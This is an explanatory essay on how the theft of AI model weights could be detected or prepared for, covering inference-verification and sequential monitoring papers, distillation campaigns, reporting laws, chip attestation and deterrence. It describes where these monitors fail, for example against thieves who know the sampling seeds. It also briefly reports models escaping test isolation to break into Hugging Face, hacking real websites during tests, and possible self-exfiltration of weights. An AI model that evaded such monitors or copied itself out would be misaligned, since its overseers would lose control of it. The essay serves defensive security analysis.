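The known cases can't show how often thieves use weights in secret. The LLaMA, miqu, Llama3-V and Pangu cases all became known because somebody published a model. The list would look the same whether governments had stolen ten other models and kept them on isolated machines or had stolen none.

Collecting more cases of this kind would not show how many have been missed. Kim and colleagues estimated the number of unseen malware certificates from the overlap between two lists, but this method works only if every case has some chance of being found. A stolen model that nobody outside the thief's organisation has ever seen could not be on either list, so the estimate would leave it out. Two lists of leaked models compiled by different people could therefore overlap almost completely, suggesting that hardly any were missing, even if many such models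 existed.

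## Can the copying of weights be noticed while it happens?

An owner has a fair chance of noticing weights being stolen if the thief has to send them out slowly through systems the owner watches. The chance is much smaller if the copying takes only a few hours or goes by another route. If the thief then runs the model in private, the copying may be the only step that involves the owner's systems. It is also the only step where the size of the weights works against the thief, because a one-terabyte file is about 30 billion times as large as a 32-byte signing key.

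### How long a theft takes

Suppose the owner has a 1% chance each day of noticing a theft in progress, independently of the other days. The chance that a theft lasting n days goes unnoticed is then 0.99^n.

| Time needed to copy the weights | Chance that nobody notices |
|---|---|
| 1 day | 99% |
| 30 days | 74% |
| 200 days | 13% |
| 365 days | 2.6% |

Each extra day of copying adds to the thief's risk of being noticed, while each private use of the stolen model adds almost none. If the owner stops the copying halfway, the thief has only half a file, which is not a working model. A 32-byte key is too small for its theft to be stopped halfway.

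The table uses the same daily chance of detection however fast the data flows, although a large flow should be easier to spot. Suppose the owner has a 26% chance of noticing a theft that takes one day. If the thief spreads the copying over 30 days and the daily chance drops to a thirtieth of that, the total chance is still about 23%. Copying slowly helps the thief much more if the flow becomes too small to stand out from normal traffic.

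Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, sort thefts by speed. A fast theft is over before people can react, for example because the intruder controls thousands of servers and takes a small part of the weights from each. An intermediate theft lasts days or weeks, so security staff have time to investigate and step in. A slow theft takes months or years, and the model may no longer be worth much by the time the thief has all the weights. They point out that any method of detection forces a thief to either risk discovery or steal more slowly.

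### Limits on outgoing data

The simplest way to slow a thief is to limit how much data can leave the machines that hold the weights. Anthropic already uses such limits, according to Rinberg and colleagues. These limits are practical because a model's answers are tiny compared with its weights.

The server described earlier produces 432 million tokens a day, which is about 1.7 gigabytes of text at roughly four bytes a token. If the owner lets no more than that leave the server, copying a one-terabyte file of weights would take about 580 days, even if the thief sent pieces of the file in place of every answer. But a company with 1,000 such servers has to let out 1.7 terabytes a day to serve its customers, so a thief who controlled all of them could copy the file in about 14 hours.

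A large service therefore can't rely on volume limits alone and must also check what it sends. Simple filters look for text that no customer would expect, such as long strings of numbers. Rinberg and colleagues think these filters take few resources and are worth having, but expect a capable thief to get past them.

### Rerunning the answers

The method that Rinberg and colleagues propose is called inference verification. It is meant for an intruder who has taken over an inference server and is sending out weights inside what look like ordinary answers. It works like this:

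1. A trusted system records each question and answer as it passes, along with the version of the model and the seed, a number from which the server derives its random choices.
2. A separate, trusted server picks some of these records at random and reruns them with the same model and seed.
3. It compares the results with the recorded answers and reports suspicious differences to the security staff.

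The seed is needed because models don't always choose the most probable token. Suppose that after "The cat sat on the", a model gives "mat" a probability of 60%, "sofa" 30% and "roof" 10%. The server uses the seed to compute a number between 0 and 1. It picks "mat" if the number is below 0.6, "sofa" if it is between 0.6 and 0.9, and "roof" if it is higher. If the number is 0.72, the server should pick "sofa". The trusted server computes 0.72 from the same seed, so if the recorded token is "mat", something has probably interfered with the answer.

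The rerun sometimes differs from an honest server's output too, because computers round numbers and the order of additions affects the result. In arithmetic with three digits, 100 plus 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. But adding the two 0.4s first gives 0.8, and 100 plus 0.8 rounds to 101. Accelerators may add numbers in a different order depending on how many requests they are handling. The rerun might therefore put the boundary between "mat" and "sofa" at 0.6001 instead of 0.6. This would change the answer for a draw of 0.60005 but not for a draw of 0.72.

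The check allows for this by estimating how likely an honest server with small rounding errors would have been to produce the recorded token. The allowance needed varies by system. When Rinberg and colleagues sent OpenAI's GPT-4o mini the same prompt and seed 1,000 times, the answers diverged at about 5% of the points where they could have. For a small Llama model on a machine the researchers controlled, the figure was 0.2%.

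Rerunning an answer takes less computation than producing it, because the trusted server already has the complete text and can check every position in one pass instead of generating one token after another. This is typically 3 to 10 times as efficient. The server evaluates each token using the recorded words before it, so one harmless difference doesn't make the rest of the answer look wrong.

Noticing the copying also requires checking only a sample of answers. If 1% of answers contain stolen data, a random sample of 460 has a 99% chance of including at least one of them. To collect 100 such answers with the same confidence, the owner would have to check 12,460.

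### A theft 200 times slower

Rinberg and colleagues tested the method on four public models with 3 to 30 billion parameters, using 500 prompts from real conversations. For the largest, Qwen3-30B-A3B, they calculated that the check would reduce the information a thief could send out without being flagged to less than 0.5% of what it would otherwise be. In their example, copying a one-terabyte model through a service that sends out 1,000 gigabytes a day would take more than 200 days instead of about one. If the theft had a 1% chance each day of being discovered by other means, the chance that nobody notices would fall from 99% to 13%.

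The 0.5% is an upper limit whatever method the thief uses. It comes from counting the tokens that the check would accept at each position. A thief could hide up to 16 bits of information at a position where the check would accept any of 65,536 tokens, but none where it would accept only one. Rinberg and colleagues expect that a real thief would manage much less.

The false-alarm rate is less clear. The paper's abstract gives a rate below 10^-2, or 1 in 100 harmless tokens, but the introduction gives 10^-2 %, or 1 in 10,000. An owner who checked 1% of the output of the server in the earlier example would rerun 4.3 million tokens a day and get about 43,000 false alarms at the higher rate or 430 at the lower one. At either rate, one flagged token is not enough reason to alert security staff. Rinberg and colleagues let each company decide how to combine the flags.

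The guarantee also requires that the trusted server be free of intruders and that the thief be unable to predict which answers the server will check or influence the random numbers. Every answer must go into the log, and nobody may alter the log afterwards. The intruder could alter DigiNotar's logs because they were on servers the intruder controlled. Rinberg and colleagues suggest keeping the records in a Merkle tree, the structure that makes changes to a Certificate Transparency log detectable, and having separate teams run several trusted servers. The trusted server also holds the weights and could leak them, but its outgoing connection can be very narrow because it only has to report its verdicts.

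The tests covered ordinary text generation but not speculative decoding, a common technique in which a small model drafts tokens and the large one checks them. Rinberg and colleagues think the method would extend to it, though perhaps with a weaker limit on how much could leak. The leading closed models are also probably much larger than 30 billion parameters and run on bigger, busier systems, where harmless differences may be more common.

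### Adding up weak evidence

A rule that is rarely wrong about one answer will still raise false alarms if it checks enough answers. If it wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000, it has a 63% chance of at least one false alarm after 1,000 answers and more than 99% after 5,000. Requiring stronger evidence before flagging an answer reduces false alarms but lets a patient thief, who leaves only weak evidence in each answer, go unnoticed.

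*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, October 2026) describes a method that keeps a running score instead. Keri Warr, who works at Anthropic, also co-wrote the earlier paper. The new method first measures how often answers in trusted, harmless traffic contain a mismatch that rounding doesn't easily explain, like "mat" for a draw of 0.72. Counting every mismatch would be nearly useless, because between 41% and 87% of harmless answers contained at least one, depending on the model.

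Suppose at most 10% of harmless answers contain such a wide mismatch. The score starts at 1, and the monitor multiplies it by 2.8 after each answer with a wide mismatch and by 0.8 after every other answer. For harmless traffic the average multiplier is at most 0.1 × 2.8 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1, so the score does not tend to grow. If 2 of the first 20 answers contain a wide mismatch, the score falls to 0.14. If 8 of them do, it rises to about 260.

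The monitor raises the alarm when the score reaches 200. A gambler who starts with one euro, makes only fair bets and never borrows has at most a 1 in 200 chance of reaching 200 euros, however long the game lasts. The same limit applies to the score, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 0.5%, whether the monitor runs for a day or for ten years. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues allow another 0.5% for the chance that their sample of harmless traffic gave too low a rate, for a total of 1%. Their actual monitor averages seven scores, for mismatches of different widths, and adjusts the multipliers based on earlier answers.

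The researchers tested the monitor on four models of up to 32 billion parameters, with 1,000 simulated streams of 250 answers for each setting. When the simulated thief did not know the seeds, the monitor raised the alarm in every stream, typically after 6 to 14 answers. It raised no alarms on harmless streams. But the streams were short and the researchers made them by resampling a smaller set of answers, so the long-run guarantee rests more on the mathematics than on this test.

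Thieves who knew the seeds were harder to detect. At the fastest of three leak rates, the monitor found the leak in every stream for two models, in 1.7% of streams for a third, and in none for the fourth, Qwen3-30B-A3B. At the slowest rate, it found almost no leaks within 250 answers. Running the monitor for months would let it check far more answers, but that would help only if the leak caused more wide mismatches than the limit set for harmless traffic allows. The two models with poor results also had more harmless mismatches. Both are mixture-of-experts models, but Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues caution that four models are too few to show that this design is the cause.

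They also tried raising an alarm at the first token that the earlier paper's classification put in the most serious category. This alarm went off on nearly every harmless stream and missed every leak by a thief without the seeds. The comparison is a little unfair, because Rinberg and colleagues had not proposed this rule.

Even the leaks that the new monitor usually missed were slow. The fastest, which it caught in only 1.7% of streams, carried about 0.046 bits per token. At that rate, leaking a terabyte would take about 170 trillion tokens, or about 13 months of output from 1,000 of the servers in the earlier example. But a 256-bit signing key would take only about 5,500 tokens, little more than a second of output from one server. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues acknowledge that their method, which protects weights because they are large, does not stop the theft of small secrets.

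The 1% limit is valid only while the traffic resembles the sample used to set it. If customers ask different kinds of questions, or the owner updates the software, the harmless mismatch rate may change, and the owner has to measure it again on traffic known to be clean. A company that changes its systems every week would have to do this often.

### Ways out that these checks do not watch

Both papers deal with one route, the answers a model sends to its users. Rinberg and colleagues list several others. An employee with legitimate access, or an intruder using that employee's account, may be able to copy the weights from a development system. Backups also contain the weights, and are only as safe as their encryption keys. Someone could steal a server or disk. Physical signals such as timing can also leak information, and the mathematical limits assume that nobody uses these signals.

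Limiting network traffic to slow a theft doesn't protect these routes, because a person can copy a terabyte onto a pocket-sized disk and walk out with it. The owner has to rely on ordinary security instead, including strict limits on who can reach the file and records of who has done so. Such records may take time to interpret, as Fireworks AI found after its break-in.

### Distillation leaves records

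Without the weights, distillation normally requires asking the original model a great many questions, and its owner's servers can record every one.

In a letter seen by Reuters, Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba of distilling Claude. Freifeld (2026), in *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*, reports that Anthropic counted more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June 2026. That is about 640,000 exchanges a day, but only about 26 a day per account. A keen customer might make that many, so the campaign would have stood out only when somebody connected the accounts.

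Anthropic had described in February how it makes such connections, when it accused three other Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. Fortune (2026) puts the three companies' total at more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* attributes over 13 million of them to MiniMax, based on data attached to the requests and signs of shared infrastructure. Anthropic also compared the timing of the requests with MiniMax's public product plans. It noticed the campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Anthropic would have seen none of this activity if MiniMax had been running a stolen copy of an Anthropic model.

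The September 2026 advisory by the NSA, CISA and FBI recommends looking for accounts that use far more than their subscription would suggest, new accounts that immediately reach their maximum usage, and individual accounts with as much traffic as a large business. The agencies also want AI companies, cloud providers and resellers to compare their records, because a campaign spread over several of them may look harmless to each. They also suggest subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers, which would make the data less useful for training. A paying customer wrongly suspected of distillation would then get worse answers.

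A company can distill a model without querying the owner's servers from its own accounts. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), a summary of a report in The Hacker News, says that some of the companies bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from resellers. The owner has a record of each conversation, but it shows an ordinary user asking for ordinary reasons. Martindale's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) suggests that direct campaigns may be simple enough to stop but that bought conversations remain "an elusive vector". The agencies' list of models that Moonshot distilled also includes gpt-oss-20b, which anyone can download from OpenAI. Moonshot could have distilled it on its own machines, and OpenAI would have had no record of this.

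Alibaba had not replied to the accusation when Chen and Zhang (2026) asked for comment for *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, an article in the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. They quote Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who said that the allegations came from "technological hegemony anxiety" and were meant to hold back China's progress, and that distillation is common across the industry. According to Martindale, China has also threatened countermeasures if the US tries to constrain Chinese AI models.

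Tian is right that distillation is common. Toner (2026) told a US Senate committee that major AI companies routinely distil their own largest models into cheaper ones, as Google does for its Gemini Flash series, and that academics distil companies' models for research. But this doesn't show whether people working for Alibaba opened thousands of accounts under false pretences. Anthropic's records could help settle that question, but they are private, unlike a Certificate Transparency log, so outsiders mostly have to trust what the company says is in them.

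The US agencies' support makes the general accusation more credible, but some details of their advisory are inconsistent. It dates DeepSeek's distillation for two of its models to between late 2024 and mid-2025, yet the American models it lists include Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025. Even with good records, the owner may have little legal remedy. Osmonbekov (2026) notes in *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO* that current US export controls do not cover large-scale unauthorised distillation.

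## What could take the place of a log for stolen weights?

No method proposed so far would let a company reliably detect that somebody is privately running a stolen copy of its model. Disclosure laws can only require a company to report what it has noticed. Chips can report which software they run or roughly where they are, but a thief can use chips that report neither. Spies may learn of a theft but keep quiet to protect a source. The remaining option is to prepare as if somebody already had the weights.

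### How hard the weights are to steal

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security reviews put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3 of RAND's five levels of protection for model weights. RAND designed level 3 to stop criminal gangs and malicious insiders, level 4 to stop the routine operations of the most capable state hackers, and level 5 to stop their highest-priority operations. The newspaper got the ratings from two people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not verify its report, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). An earlier blog post, *Closing the AI Security Gap* (attacksurfaceai), also judged the leading companies' security broadly equivalent to level 3.

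Anthropic objected that RAND had carried out the assessments without access to the company's internal systems. An outsider could easily get the exact level wrong, but Anthropic had already conceded the main point in its *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August. The report has an appendix on weight security, which ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) summarises. Anthropic built its protections against criminals, activists and corporate spies. It puts sophisticated insiders out of scope, along with states that string together software flaws nobody else knows about. It says no developer of leading models meets the higher standard of protecting against both. RAND expects some protection against insiders at level 3, so excluding sophisticated insiders might explain a rating just below that level.

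The appendix lists ten controls, including limits on outgoing data, approval by two people before anyone can access the weights, and a fresh login every hour for the most powerful cloud accounts. Anthropic blacked out its caveats on six of the ten and did not identify the six. It also expects stealing the weights to become more tempting by comparison as it blocks distillation and checks its customers more strictly.

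In September 2026, three researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, broke into OpenAI with the help of Anthropic's Claude (CBS News, *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model*, 2026). They were taking part in a bug-hunting programme, according to Rao's *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* (2026). Getting a company's weights out is harder than breaking in, but an intelligence agency has many more than three people to work on it.

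A security level is an estimate of how hard a theft would be. It can't tell anyone whether a theft has happened.

### Laws that require companies to report a theft

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to report any "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The term covers "unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of, the model weights" only if this "results in death or bodily injury".

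New York's RAISE Act was originally broader than California's law. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 covered "theft, misappropriation, malicious use, inadvertent release, unauthorized access, or escape of the model weights", provided the event gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", even if nobody had yet been hurt. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December in return for amendments that brought its definitions into line with California's, though New York kept a shorter reporting deadline.

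Companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must report serious cybersecurity breaches, including "(self-)exfiltration of model weights". The "self-" covers a model that copies its own weights out. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes how the company's models got past the controls meant to isolate them during a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. That incident has made it easier to imagine a model copying out its own weights. The code, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The act's duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later.

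| Rule | In force from | When a theft of weights counts | Time to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | If it leads to death or bodily injury | 15 days |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | 1 January 2027 | As in California | 72 hours |
| EU code of practice | 2 August 2025 (duties under the AI Act) | If it is a serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |

Suppose a foreign agency copies a model on 1 March, and the company finds out on 1 June. Under the EU code, the company has until 6 June to tell the EU's AI Office. California's rule doesn't yet require a report, because nobody has been hurt. In August the agency uses the model to plan an attack on a hospital network, and a patient dies. California's rule would give the company 15 days to report, starting when it discovered that the theft had led to the death. It may never discover this, because the agency planned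 the attack on its own machines.

If the company had not found out in June, neither rule would have led to a report. All these duties depend on what the company knows, and a company can go a long time without noticing a problem in its own operations. From May 2025 until April 2026, about 50,000 contractors used Anthropic's models without the filters that block help with biological weapons. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the record of what they would have caught. In a separate case, a few contractors obtained an access code for several models, including one of Anthropic's most capable. Anthropic learned of it from an outside tip, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Nobody took weights in either case.

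Anthropic also failed to notice when its models hacked real websites during tests. The blogger thezvi (2026) points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company found three such incidents only when it reviewed old test runs after similar trouble at OpenAI. In a letter, Rep. Casar's office in the US Congress asks whether Anthropic can now affirm that these three were the only ones among the 141,006 runs it reviewed. A regulator asking about stolen weights would face the same difficulty, because a company can honestly answer that it knows of no theft even if one has happened.

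These laws help with the third of the four conditions for misuse to come to light, which is getting a record to somebody who can act on it. That is useful because one victim's discovery can expose many others, as the State Department's did when it led Microsoft to the rest of Storm-0558's targets. Without a duty to report, a company may say nothing. A hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023, and the public first heard about it from the New York Times more than a year later.

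A law could also help with the fourth condition by requiring companies to look for signs of copying. SB 53 already requires large developers to publish how they secure unreleased weights, and the EU code requires its signatories to name the attackers their security is meant to stop. Anthropic (2026) proposed in June that developers publish a risk report at least every six months. A regulator could add two questions to such a report, asking who searched the access records for signs of copying and how far back those records go. DigiNotar's daily check had stopped working without anyone noticing, and a question like the first might have revealed that. Such a question would not help against a thief who left no trace in the records.

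### Asking the chip what it is running

Some processors can prove which software they have loaded, a process called attestation. It uses the same kind of signature as a website's certificate:

1. At the factory, the maker puts a private key inside the chip and signs a certificate for the matching public key.
2. When the machine starts, it computes a digest of each piece of software it loads.
3. Someone who wants to check the machine, the verifier, sends it a random number.
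4. The chip signs the digests together with that number, so that nobody can reuse an old answer.
5. The verifier checks the signature and compares the digests with a list of approved software.

If the approved inference program has the digest 41 and an intruder changes the program, the chip might report 58, and the verifier would refuse to trust the changed program.

An AI company can use this check to protect its weights by storing them encrypted and sending the decryption key only to machines that pass. NVIDIA has supported this since its H100 processors. An intruder who copies the encrypted file can't run it. But if he finds the weights decrypted somewhere else, perhaps on a researcher's development system, he can run them on his own server, which doesn't have to pass the check.

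To detect stolen weights, a government would have to make every chip report regularly on what it is running, and stop working if it didn't. Even then, the reports might not reveal much, because a thief can use the same free inference program as everyone else, and the program's digest would look normal. The chip could also report a digest of the weights, which the verifier could compare with a list of models that only their owners should have. But a thief could evade this check by adding a millionth to one of a trillion weights, which would change the digest completely while leaving the model's answers practically the same. Some fingerprints survive such changes, but someone has to examine the weights to check them, so honest users would have to hand theirs over too. Alternatively, chips could refuse to run any model that isn't on a permitted list, but then anyone who trained a new model would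 need a permit to run it.

Attestation also depends on a signing key staying secret inside a machine that the thief owns. In October 2025 researchers published TEE.fail, an attack in which they attached less than $1,000 worth of equipment to a server's memory, extracted Intel attestation keys and forged reports. They could also make an NVIDIA processor appear to be running in its protected mode when it was not. Intel's scheme signs with P-256, the curve that Chrome is about to stop accepting from CAs, so anyone who could compute P-256 private keys from public ones could forge these reports without touching the machine.

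### Asking the chip where it is

Location checks are simpler. A server in a known place sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it and sends it back, and the server measures how long this took. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets the answer in 3 milliseconds, the signal travelled at most 600 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 300 kilometres. An answer from Beijing, about 4,500 kilometres away, would take at least 45 milliseconds. A smuggler can delay an answer to make a chip seem farther away, but he can't make it arrive faster than light allows. To make a chip in Beijing seem to be in Singapore, he would have to extract its key and answer from a computer in Singapore.

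The Chip Security Act, introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, would have the Commerce Department require advanced AI chips to have a way to verify their location before export. The requirement would start within 180 days of the bill becoming law. Exporters would have to tell the department if they learned that a chip had been moved to an unauthorised place or tampered with. In August 2025, after Chinese authorities summoned NVIDIA to explain alleged security risks in a chip it sold in China, the company argued against building "kill switches" or back doors into chips. In December it said it was building location software that customers could choose to install.

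These measures are meant to stop chip smuggling, and they may work well for that. A thief with stolen weights can avoid them by using chips sold before any such rule, or Chinese chips such as Huawei's, which American law cannot force to report. The thief may also need very few chips, since one server with eight processors can run a model with a trillion weights.

He could even use a chip that is supposed to answer, and disconnect it. Its silence would be a weak signal, because faults, repairs and bad connections also silence chips. If a million chips are abroad and one in a thousand is silent at any time for these reasons, that makes 1,000 silent chips, enough for 125 such servers. An inspector would have to visit them all to find one running a stolen model, and would then have to recognise the model.

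A chip check can restore the first two conditions by making the thief's machine check in with someone who records its response. This works only if the thief depends on chips covered by the rule. A criminal group that rents or buys ordinary processors might depend on them, but the states most likely to steal a leading model mostly don't.

### What a government could find out

An intelligence agency can spy on the thief's emails, staff and computers without waiting for the thief to show the model to anyone. In 2018 the Dutch newspaper de Volkskrant reported that the Dutch intelligence service AIVD had broken into the network of Cozy Bear, a Russian hacking group, in 2014. The Dutch could watch the group at work and saw its members on a security camera near their office. When the group attacked the US State Department in November 2014, the Dutch warned the Americans.

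A company can check its own systems and ask other companies what they have seen. A government can also intercept messages and recruit an informer in a foreign laboratory, which a company could not lawfully do, as well as track chip purchases and photograph data centres from space. Photographs won't identify a stolen model, but an intercepted message in which an engineer asks why a copied tokenizer gives odd results might.

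The AI companies are trying to get closer to this world. They have hired from the US intelligence agencies, according to *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026). Brianna Rosen, a former White House National Security Council official who has studied security at OpenAI and Anthropic, wants the government to give the companies classified assessments of the threat, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026). Those assessments would address the third condition. Intelligence most often fails to meet that condition as a substitute for a log, because an agency may keep quiet to protect its source. The company also can't check what an agency tells it, or know how to interpret the agency's silence.

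### Deterrence needs somebody to see

Governments might also deter theft by threatening to punish it, but the threat works only if the thief thinks exposure is likely enough. Suppose a state values a stolen model at 10 units and would lose 50 if punished. The threat would deter it only if it put the chance of exposure above 20%. If it put the chance at 2%, the punishment would have to exceed 500 units, and the state might not believe a threat that large.

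*Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes a broader kind of deterrence called mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. They argue that no great power would let a rival gain a decisive lead through AI. If one state seemed close to such a lead, others would sabotage its project, first by hacking the training run and, if that failed, by attacking the power plants or data centres. The threat of sabotage is meant to deter every state from trying. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War idea that neither side would start a nuclear war it could not survive.

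This works only if states can see each other's projects in time. Satellites can detect a missile launch within seconds, but progress in AI happens inside computers. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argued in 2025 that MAIM has an observability problem, because a state could make a breakthrough in its methods without building anything a rival would notice. A state might overestimate its rival and attack a harmless data centre, or underestimate it and act too late.

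Stolen weights make this harder. To train a leading model, a state needs an enormous data centre for months, which its rivals can watch or sabotage. A state that steals the finished model skips that stage and could have the model as soon as it is copied. Its rivals' estimates, made by counting processors, would not change. They could still try to disrupt whatever the state did next with the model, if they knew about it.

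MAIM is also in tension with better security. Levels 4 and 5 would keep out foreign spies, whether they want to steal a model or only to find out how far the project has got. If American companies reached level 5, China would know less about their progress and might assume the worst. The weights should still be protected, because an intruder who gets in to look may also be able to copy them. But governments relying on MAIM would probably need to share some information deliberately, such as the size and timing of their largest training runs.

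### Acting as if the weights were already gone

Security engineers often plan on the assumption that an intruder is already inside. For signing keys, this means replacing the key regularly, even without signs of theft. Replacing a model's weights doesn't disable a stolen copy, so for AI models the assumption has to affect what a company builds and how others prepare.

Preparation is the easier part. Before the general release of its Mythos models, Anthropic found that they were much better at attacking software than earlier models. It held them back and started Project Glasswing to work with others on securing important software. Once a flaw is fixed, no one can exploit it, including a government with a stolen copy of the model, so the work is useful whether or not a theft has taken place.

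The NSA's December 2026 warning about cryptography follows a similar logic, since there is no public evidence that an adversary has the methods the AI companies found. Faisal notes that an adversary might get them by theft or through its own research. If a model found these methods, its weights may be enough to find them again, and the companies that hold the weights reportedly can't keep out a determined state. Waiting for proof of theft would be a poor plan because nobody expects to get it.

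Preparation can be worth the money even if theft is fairly unlikely. If spending $200 million on fixing software would avoid $1 billion of damage from a stolen model, the work is worth doing whenever the chance of theft is above 20%. It may be worth doing below that too, since other attackers use the same flaws.

Deciding what to train is harder. Suppose a model would bring benefits of 10 and, if stolen, harm of 50. At a 10% chance of theft, the expected harm is 5, and training looks worthwhile. If the company treats theft as certain, the expected harm is 50, and it should not train the model. Treating theft as certain therefore rules out models that a company confident in its security would build, along with any medicine or science they would have produced. Above a 20% chance of theft, both approaches reject the model. Since a successful theft may leave no trace, a company with no known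 thefts can't conclude that its chance is low. Most of the people harmed would also not be the ones who benefit, which is a reason for outsiders to have a say. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that the labs "should frankly be required to do a lot more".

Anthropic's practice falls between the two. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) includes recommendations for the whole industry, one of which, by thezvi's account, is that the theft of weights should not significantly raise the risk of a catastrophe, even if malicious insiders have a high level of access. But the company has also trained a model, known publicly only as Model 2, that is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 and that it uses only internally. Thezvi writes that it would be "extremely bad" if someone stole Model 2, and objects that Anthropic still treats state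 attackers as beyond the scope of its protections. If the weights are stolen, having kept the model internal protects nobody from the thief, and may make things worse because outside defenders have had no chance to use the model first.

At the end of November 2026, Anthropic came closer to making its training schedule depend on security. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the company announced a delay of at least six weeks for its latest model, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he could extend it if he was not satisfied with "our safety and security progress by January". SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Delays the Training of Its Latest AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that the delay applies to the training itself. The reported concern was unauthorised hacking by the model, and neither account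 attributes the delay to an assumed theft.

Protection against states would take much more than six weeks. Rosen says a company would have to cut its systems off from outside networks, control its suppliers more tightly and let fewer employees near sensitive information, all of which could slow its research. A company that does this alone may lose its lead to a competitor with weaker security, and a thief could then steal from the competitor instead. This is the best argument against leaving the decision to each company, but it is a weaker objection to a rule that binds them all.

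Another objection is that a company that assumes theft will stop trying to prevent it. But prevention is still worthwhile under that assumption because it can delay the theft. A state that gets a model a year late gains much less from it, and software makers can use the year to fix the flaws the model would have exploited. Supporters of open models might instead argue that, if rival governments already have the weights, secrecy only keeps everyone else from having them. But a government with a private copy has reasons to use it sparingly and not share it, while publication would also give the model to criminals who could never have stolen it.
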